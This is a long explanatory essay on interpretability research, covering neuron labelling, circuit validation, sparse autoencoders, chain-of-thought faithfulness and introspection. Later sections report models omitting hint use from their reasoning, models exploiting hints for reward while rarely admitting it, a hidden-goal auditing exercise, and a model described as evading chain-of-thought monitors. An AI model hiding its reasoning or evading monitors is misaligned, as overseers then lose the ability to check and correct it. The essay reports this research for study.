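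Other researchers start from the opposite assumption, that a neuron can have several distinct meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that breaks a neuron's behaviour into small conditions and groups them by meaning. For example, it may split one neuron's behaviour into a cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions. Researchers tend to find either one central meaning or several, depending on which they look for. They therefore can't count the polysemantic neurons in a model until they agree on when two meanings count as the same.

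### From 1.7% to 90%

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. This is the essay's most widely quoted number. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, his project at OpenAI interpreted about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, even by its most generous measure. That same year, Anthropic's researchers scored how interpretable neurons were in a small one-layer model, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

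The 1.7% and 90% figures are not on the same scale, as *I Can See Everything* also points out. In the OpenAI project, GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active, wrote a short explanation of the neuron, and then used that explanation to predict its activation on each token. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

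Cammarata has since looked at GPT-2 XL again with modern AI tools. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons now seem to him to have one main meaning.

| | OpenAI project, 2023 | New look at GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Audit of Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers judged | Whole neurons | Whole neurons | Each sign of a neuron's activation |
| What counted as success | A short explanation predicts over half of the variation in activation | One main meaning | One main job |
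| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The second column is the most informative because it covers the same model as in 2023, GPT-2 XL, so the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools or an easier test. The rise is too large to be chance, since a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points.

The test did become easier. Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 on one token about the Titanic and 1 on each of 200 tokens about other voyages. The squared activations total 100 for the Titanic and 200 for the other voyages, so the explanation "the Titanic" captures only a third of the variation, and the neuron would fail the 2023 test. Someone who looks mainly at its strong activations would say it has one main function.

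The 2023 test also counted every mistake by GPT-4 against the neuron. Some mistakes of this kind come from the tools. One of Cammarata's tools analyzed only the text before each token, so it reported that the Titanic neuron had unrelated jobs. In many of these cases, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to follow. So the 1.7% probably underestimates the share of neurons people could ever understand. But a person who accepts any plausible theme can overestimate that share.

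Counting poles makes a further difference. In GPT-2 XL, a neuron's activation is either positive or close to zero. Many newer models, including Qwen's, multiply two values instead:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the token's vector, and g and u are two lists of weights that belong to the neuron. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, it is about −5.7. Each sign is a pole, and Cammarata counts the two separately. A neuron with one meaning when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative could therefore count as two successes, so some neurons could have two meanings even if every pole passed the test.

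Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure, which depends on how weak an activation one includes and what one counts as a single thing. He says he included it because early readers of the essay felt lost without a rough number. In the sets of neurons he has examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". But an OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that people might remember the essay as a major moment in the history of science. *I Can See Everything* also quotes Evžen Wybitul, who observed that the most excited readers worked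 at OpenAI but not on interpretability. Interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who built the readable networks with sparse weights, said only that it was fine.

### How many neurons matter for one token?

A neuron can be easy to interpret without being important to the model. In 2018, DeepMind deleted neurons from networks and found that the easily interpretable ones, such as those active only for cats, were no more important than the confusing ones. A high proportion of interpretable neurons is therefore weak evidence that researchers understand a model, unless they also know what the model depends on.

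Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two colleagues, on 10 November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the feed-forward part of each layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers ranked the neurons in the chosen experts by the strength of their activation and set the weakest 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

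Because the selection was different for every token, the result means that only a small proportion of the model's neurons matter much at any one moment, not that the model could do without 92.2% of them. Tigges and colleagues also found that most of a neuron's influence on later parts of the network comes from its most extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%. This supports Cammarata's decision to judge a neuron mainly by its strong activations.

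The increase in loss that Tigges and colleagues call modest looks larger when compared with the scaling law. With the corrected constants, only 0.15 of Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 was above the estimated entropy of the text. A 2.9% rise in Chinchilla's loss would add about 0.06, more than a third of that 0.15. The figures for Qwen's model would differ, but the example shows that a small percentage of the total loss can be a substantial share of what a model has left to learn. An average can also hide serious damage to a rare but important ability.

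Even if a model depends on only a few hundred neurons per layer, each could have a function that nobody can put into words, so Tigges and colleagues also asked what the neurons do. They traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", each a distinct role in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the rest had a small number of modes.

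This is a better criterion than a common theme in the texts because it depends on causes and effects inside the network, but it leaves room to argue about definitions. One neuron in the paper has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" share an ending, so Cammarata could call the second mode an offshoot of the first, but Nanda could still call the neuron polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues themselves accept that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

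### Can a description predict what a neuron does?

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each neuron in ordinary language. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a language model read a description of a neuron and judged whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages that did not activate the neuron were random text. Random text is easy to rule out, so a description such as "places in the western United States" would usually distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones, even if the neuron did not respond to Utah or Nevada. The test shows that the descriptions identify the right general topic, but not that they specify exactly what activates each neuron.

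An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive for rare events. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron is active and when it isn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but would wrongly select 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its selections would be correct. This would matter to anyone using the descriptions to predict the neuron's activity in ordinary text.

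Huang, Geiger and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). A neuron said to represent a concept should be active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. They applied this standard to OpenAI's 2023 explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the explanations given with the most confidence.

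In the simulation test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which raised the loss, and then replaced its activations with values that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. For strong activations, the predicted values removed 73% of the increase in loss that a perfect simulation could have removed. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could remove 0.008 of that, the predicted values would remove about 0.006.

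This is the most demanding of the three tests, because a description succeeds only if it supplies what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. But it covers only strong activations and the damage from losing one neuron. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons at once in their network for modular addition. If researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once in Qwen's model, the missing 27% for each could add up, or many of the errors could cancel out. A good result from that test would be much stronger evidence that the descriptions explain the model.

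For the last test, the agents used the descriptions to write new text that would activate the neurons. Some of this text produced higher activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to achieve this, so the descriptions must identify something that activates the neurons. But they could still be incomplete. If a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, an agent could write text that activates it strongly from a description that mentions only Colorado.

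### Larger models need more neurons per token

All these results on sparsity come from one model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported the same kind of test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The researchers set the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

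In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed per token still rose about twentyfold. The other families show the same pattern, though much more weakly:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
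|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of the rise may come from the method. A larger model starts with a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller amount, and the model has to stay closer to its original predictions. This is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

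The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure of 92.2%, which covers only the experts that the router chooses. The Qwen model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire's test left it untouched. In the chosen experts, the test kept 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer, or 7.8%. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert as well, the proportion kept was about 18%. When they ranked all the active neurons together and removed the weakest, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. By both of these measures the model is still sparse, but less so than by Goodfire's.

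Neurons in mixture-of-experts models can look specific because of the tokens their expert receives. If a router sends mostly numbers to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to be about numbers. In two of these models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering procedure instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent order in those two models therefore comes from the sorting, not the neurons. The researchers have not repeated this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

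The title of the post claims more than the study establishes, because the study measures how many neurons matter, not whether people can understand them. A model might need 286,000 neurons for one token and have a clear label for each. But reading those labels at one per second would take a person 79 hours, and the next token would need a new list. Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. If that is right, larger models could have simpler parts and still need longer explanations.

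### What labels leave unexplained

Labels for neurons are becoming widely available. On 9 November, Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability data, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its users. But a list of labelled parts doesn't show how the parts combine, so a fully labelled model could still be hard to understand.

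For example, the Clock and Pizza networks used different algorithms, but someone who had only labelled what they represented could have described both in the same words.

Nanda worries mainly about such combinations. As Hindustan Times paraphrases him, people may understand some of what a neuron does, but it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. The example is fanciful, but the number of possible combinations is a real obstacle. By the figures above, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which form nearly 900 billion pairs.

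The design of transformers makes the problem harder. Neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, which has only a few thousand numbers for each token. A later layer receives only the sum of these outputs, so it can't recover the separate values of hundreds of thousands of neurons. The residual stream can therefore have superposition even if each neuron has one clear meaning. Like attribution graphs, neuron labels leave out how attention heads select which earlier words to use.

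In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of a sparse autoencoder's features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject, as in the sentence about the postman's letters. They also found small groups of neurons that represent the step from a city to its state, and changed the model's answers by intervening on them. The paper supports Cammarata's claim that researchers can work with neurons directly, but only for tasks on which other methods had already succeeded, and it does not extend the explanations to open-ended conversation.

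Cammarata responds to the problem of combinations by arguing that understanding accumulates. As in a crossword, each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean, so he thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to extract one vague concept from it, such as deception. He expects that a model's deceptive behaviour comes from smaller building blocks, which researchers will find only by looking. He calls it "highly speculative" that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs. The crossword comparison assumes that a wrong answer will eventually conflict with its neighbours, but a wrong description may not if it is vague enough to fit many of them.

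If Cammarata's work succeeds, the practical benefits would be large. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on that work, imagines developers weakening the parts of a model that produce cheating and monitoring its internal activity for deception while people use it. It also warns that Cammarata may be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows from them. That seems the most reasonable view so far. The evidence gives good reason to think that many more neurons have a describable main function than researchers believed in 2023, but much weaker reason to think that people can now explain how a language model produces its answers.

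Most of this evidence has not been peer reviewed. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, published the essay and the companion paper itself, and it benefits if people believe that models are readable. The study of 23 models is also self-published, and its researchers had not posted before on the forum where it appeared. They plan to test the claim about 90% of neuron poles next, and they don't need Goodfire's permission because Qwen3-32B is an open model.

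## How can an explanation of a model be shown to be true?

Calling something a neuron for Colorado, or drawing a graph that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin, makes a claim about causes inside the model. A plausible claim can still be wrong, so researchers test it in three ways. They check whether the parts named in the explanation produce the behaviour without the rest of the network (sufficiency), whether the behaviour fails without those parts (necessity), and whether the explanation predicts the results of interventions not used to construct it.

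Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, set out the usual measures. To test sufficiency, researchers cut a circuit out of the network, run it alone and compare its answers with the full network's:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (all inputs tested)

To test an explanation's predictions, researchers write it as a short algorithm with intermediate steps. They change the value of one step, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. They call the share of matches interchange intervention accuracy. Replacing Texas with California was a test of this kind, because an algorithm that first finds the state and then its capital predicts the answer "Sacramento".

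### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose someone claims that attention head A carries the plural from "letters" to the verb in "The letters that the postman dropped were wet". They switch off every other head that might do this, and the model still writes "were", so A is sufficient. Then they switch the other heads back on and switch off only A. The model still writes "were", because head B does the same job. A is therefore not necessary, and the claim leaves out part of the mechanism.

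Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) lists self-repair among the obstacles to a complete explanation of a network. When one part of a network is damaged, other parts can take over its role, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.

A claim can also pass both of these tests and still be wrong about what a part does. Suppose A is the only head involved, but the subject was also the first noun in every sentence the researchers tried. They can't tell whether A carries the number of the subject or of the first noun. "On the tables, the letter that the postman dropped" can distinguish these possibilities because its first noun is plural and its subject is singular. The researchers can take A's output from this sentence and put it into the original one. The model should then switch to "was" if A carries the subject's number, but still write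 "were" if A carries the first noun's number.

The explanation of the modular addition network did well on all three tests. Explanations of commercial models have a more mixed record. In one case, an intervention on a model adding 36 and 59 produced 91 instead of the predicted 92.

### Many explanations of one small network

Passing the tests would be weaker evidence for an explanation if several incompatible explanations could pass them. Méloux and colleagues checked whether this happens in a network small enough to try every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits with a circuit error of zero.

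They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. If researchers count any value above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, which is on when at least one input is 1. If they set the threshold at 1.5, it is an AND gate, which is on only when both inputs are 1. Both interpretations fit the neuron's value on every input, but they lead to different accounts of how the later neurons reach the answer.

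Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The team counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could carry out. They tested only two candidate algorithms, and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to groups of neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had such matches, so even testing by intervention did not rule out either one.

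When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

Some of these conflicts are less serious than they appear from the totals. The 85 circuits passed only the test of sufficiency. If two circuits can each do the job alone, any part that belongs to only one of them is unnecessary, so a test of necessity would show that many of the circuits are incomplete. Describing the circuits as logic gates also creates some of the disagreement. The neuron that adds its inputs holds a count, which "OR" and "AND" both describe only roughly.

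In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one. The number of explanations did fall when they trained a network to compute several gates at once, at least up to four. This is encouraging because language models learn many tasks, which may also reduce the number of possible explanations. But nobody has shown that the problem disappears in large models, and Méloux and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it does.

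They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. This argument is strong for XOR, which has only four possible inputs. But a language model has far more inputs than anyone can test, so two explanations that agree on every tested prompt may disagree on the next one.

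### A mapping that can match anything

To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers need a mapping, a rule that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers can match any algorithm to any network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex.

The proof needs only mild conditions. Different inputs must produce different activations, and the later layers must be able to produce every output from some activation. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the input from the activations and compute what the algorithm would do. After an intervention, it can choose activations that lead to the required output. The mapping therefore does the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

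Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. In their task, a model has to continue a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". They trained a flexible mapping between an algorithm for the task and the activations of untrained language models with random parameters, and got an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models in Pythia, an open family of research models, although those models can't do the task.

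Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings, in which a feature corresponds to a direction or a small set of directions. The interventions on Texas and California moved the activations along fixed directions, so the proof does not undermine them. But evidence is growing that networks store some information in ways that no linear mapping can capture. Researchers may miss this information if they allow only linear mappings, but they may find algorithms that aren't there if they allow more complicated ones. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to settle this trade-off, but they found that as training progresses, a simpler mapping is enough to match the algorithm perfectly. The complexity of the mapping is therefore evidence of what the network has learned, and researchers could report it alongside the accuracy.

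### Readable features in untrained networks

An untrained network is also a useful check on sparse autoencoders. If they find equally convincing features in a trained model and in one with random parameters, those features alone aren't evidence of what the trained model learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each model and on versions whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, the same model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case ranks above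 a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. Heap and colleagues also made a version that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Its scores stayed close to chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

The random networks probably inherit their structure from the text. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, almost all of them zero, and D turns the list into a shorter vector. Multiplying x by a table of random parameters W gives

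Wx = (WD)z

The same few features still determine the result, and an autoencoder can find them even though they now point in new directions. Experiments on small artificial networks suggest that non-linear layers also preserve this structure and may strengthen it. A random network can therefore have a feature for the word "iguana" simply because the word always enters the network as the same vector.

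Heap and colleagues did find that autoencoder features from trained and random models differ in how many different tokens activate them. In trained models, features in later layers depended less and less on a single token, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The gap in the description scores was also larger for small models. The experiment is a reason to doubt the average score as evidence, but not to doubt each individual feature. A random network also couldn't have passed the test with Texas and California, because it doesn't name state capitals.

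*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which ICML accepted in 2026, tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features the researchers had chosen. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. So an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well even when most of the features it has learned are wrong.

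### A contest with a simpler method

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders were good enough to be useful. They chose a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and compared the autoencoders with a linear probe. A linear probe computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the model's activation vector, and w and b come from training on labelled examples. The team used a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 2 family. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others that differed in kind from the training prompts. They expected the autoencoders to do well on these new kinds of prompt, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

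The linear probe generalized better to new kinds of prompt than the detectors built from autoencoder features. Its AUROC was 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. A detector that used only the best single feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse than the probe on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

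The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals. With the original autoencoder, the probe's AUROC was about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones. The copy had therefore lost information that the probe needed to generalise.

Smith and colleagues give reasons why this result is less damaging to the autoencoders than it looks. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no short list of features for it. The features also helped the team clean their data. One feature responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Fixing such flaws presumably helped the linear probe too. A successful probe shows that the activations contain certain information, but not how the model computes or uses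 it, so it isn't a rival explanation of the mechanism.

Other groups were similarly disappointed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods did about as well as autoencoders even at spotting accidental patterns and poor data, where autoencoders had seemed promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recalls that early gains kept disappearing once they built a strong simple method to compare against. They could not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

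Google DeepMind's interpretability team then reduced its work on autoencoders, and by December 2025 near-complete reverse engineering was no longer its main goal. It now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a more distant aim. In one such exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who had not been told the goal tried to discover it. This is close to an ideal test of an explanation because the researchers who trained the model know the right answer. The team still values autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, including hidden goals, and accepts that more ambitious work might succeed with more time.

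The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who measure both understanding and performance will end up pursuing performance alone. Google DeepMind concedes part of this. A lie detector that only catches a model when it writes that it should lie could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real deception. The risk is smaller when the task is to predict something new about the mechanism, because predicting the effect of an unfamiliar intervention usually requires knowing why the mechanism works, while building a successful detector doesn't.

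### Why a model's own reasons are not enough

Asking the model is a much easier way to get an explanation, but its reply is another output that itself needs explaining. The model produces the reply one token at a time, using the same parameters that produced the original answer. People who rate responses during training can judge whether a reason is plausible, but they can't see whether it is true. The model that claimed to carry the 1 when it added 36 and 59 gave a plausible reason of this kind.

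A model's explanation of its own answer may be true. Through attention, the model can use vectors that it computed at earlier tokens, so information about how it reached the answer may still be available when it explains itself. Experiments have to test whether it uses this information.

A chain of thought is a better candidate for an explanation because the model writes it before the answer and then reads it, so the text can be one of the causes of the answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. Even when the answer depends on the text, the text may leave out something else that influenced the answer.

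### Planted hints

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often chains of thought leave out an influence that the experimenters already know about. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model chose the hinted answer only when the hint was there, they took the hint to be the cause. They then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it:

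faithfulness rate = (changed answers where the text admits using the hint) / (all answers changed by the hint)

When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, did so 39% of the time. Young reports that chains of thought that concealed a hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before the gains levelled off. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

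Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a claim that the model had chosen the hinted answer before. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 81.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1 that writes a chain of thought. A model's size had little to do with its rate.

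DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria for acknowledgement were broader, and the model itself may have changed in the meantime. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, had obtained 59% for the same model, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained in reasoning. The judging method alone can change the score. For Qwen3.5-27B, one of Young's two methods gave 68.3% and the other 98.9%.

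These numbers therefore don't measure a fixed property of a model. The differences between hints are more informative. Models acknowledged a hint about unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A reader who judged the model's openness by the harmful hints would be badly wrong about the helpful ones.

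The final answer a user sees may be even less complete than the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the 12 models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final answers are usually short, and nobody had asked the models to list what influenced them. The study also has a single author, and the version described here is a preprint.

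The researchers in all of these experiments planted the influence and so knew what to look for, but ordinary users do not. Even if a model's explanations mentioned 90% of influences, users could not tell from the text which answers were affected by the rest.

Baker and colleagues, whom Young also discusses, argue that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without reporting every cause, as long as it often reveals the kinds of behaviour that people worry about. Researchers call this more limited property monitorability. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out a complicated plan to carry it out.

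### Can a model observe its own states?

Recent experiments check a model's self-reports against a change that researchers have made to its internals. The researchers find the pattern of activations that represents a concept, add it to the model's activations during an unrelated task, and ask whether the model notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models have at least a limited ability to notice such changes. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest and most capable models in the study, did best. The paper also warns that models may make up claims about their mental states.

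An added pattern for "bread" can make a model write about bread whether or not it has noticed anything, so it matters how researchers score the replies. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about. A reply counts as a detection only if the model reports noticing a thought before or while it names the concept.

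*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, even though its residual stream contained a clear signal of the injection. That signal weakened in the last layers. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

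The model could also identify the concept to some extent. The information its answers gave about which of nine concepts was correct rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If the nine were equally likely, perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the better result was about a third of the maximum.

Such results make it harder to dismiss every self-report as imitation. They also show how unreliable self-reports are, since an extra document took the model from almost always denying an injected concept to often detecting one. Noticing an injected concept is also much easier than explaining a particular answer, which would require the model to identify the causes and how they combined. People can confirm a report about an injected concept only because they control the activations, so introspection can add to research on mechanisms but can't yet replace it.

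### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Chains of thought may not stay as informative as they are now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests, it evaded the company's monitors.

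These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than how it usually behaves. In other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and calls for ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

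Future model designs could make this more urgent. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern over looped transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing a token. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following OpenAI and going further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

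## How well can behaviour be predicted without knowing the mechanism?

Developers can forecast some properties of a model accurately without being able to explain how it works. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a scaling law to training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also forecast how often the model would solve a set of programming problems, using runs with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

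Broad capability indices, which combine the results of many tests into one score, also tend to follow steady trends, partly because of averaging. Suppose an index averages 100 tests, and models fail each test completely below a certain size and pass it completely above that size. If those sizes are spread out evenly, the index rises by about one point at a time, even though every test shows a sudden jump. Someone could extend the trend correctly without knowing which test the next model will pass.

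The loss is also an average over many kinds of prediction, so a correct forecast of it doesn't show how well a model will do on each kind. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a paradox that Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022: models improve predictably with scale, but nobody can determine in advance which abilities will appear or when.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tests, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives three-digit addition as one example.

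Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
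|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that measures such as the probability of each token often follow a smooth curve where accuracy jumps. Accuracy can seem to leap as models grow because a test may miss an ability that is only rare. At a success rate of 0.1%, for example, a test of 200 questions would most likely record no correct answers.

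*Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still treats whether abilities appear suddenly as contested, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) claims abrupt changes even in small models. The two sides also don't always mean the same thing by "emergent". *Large Language Models and Emergence* notes that some studies call an ability emergent merely because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* objects that definitions based on the shape of a graph ignore the mechanism, and that whether an ability counts as emergent can depend on which small models researchers tested.

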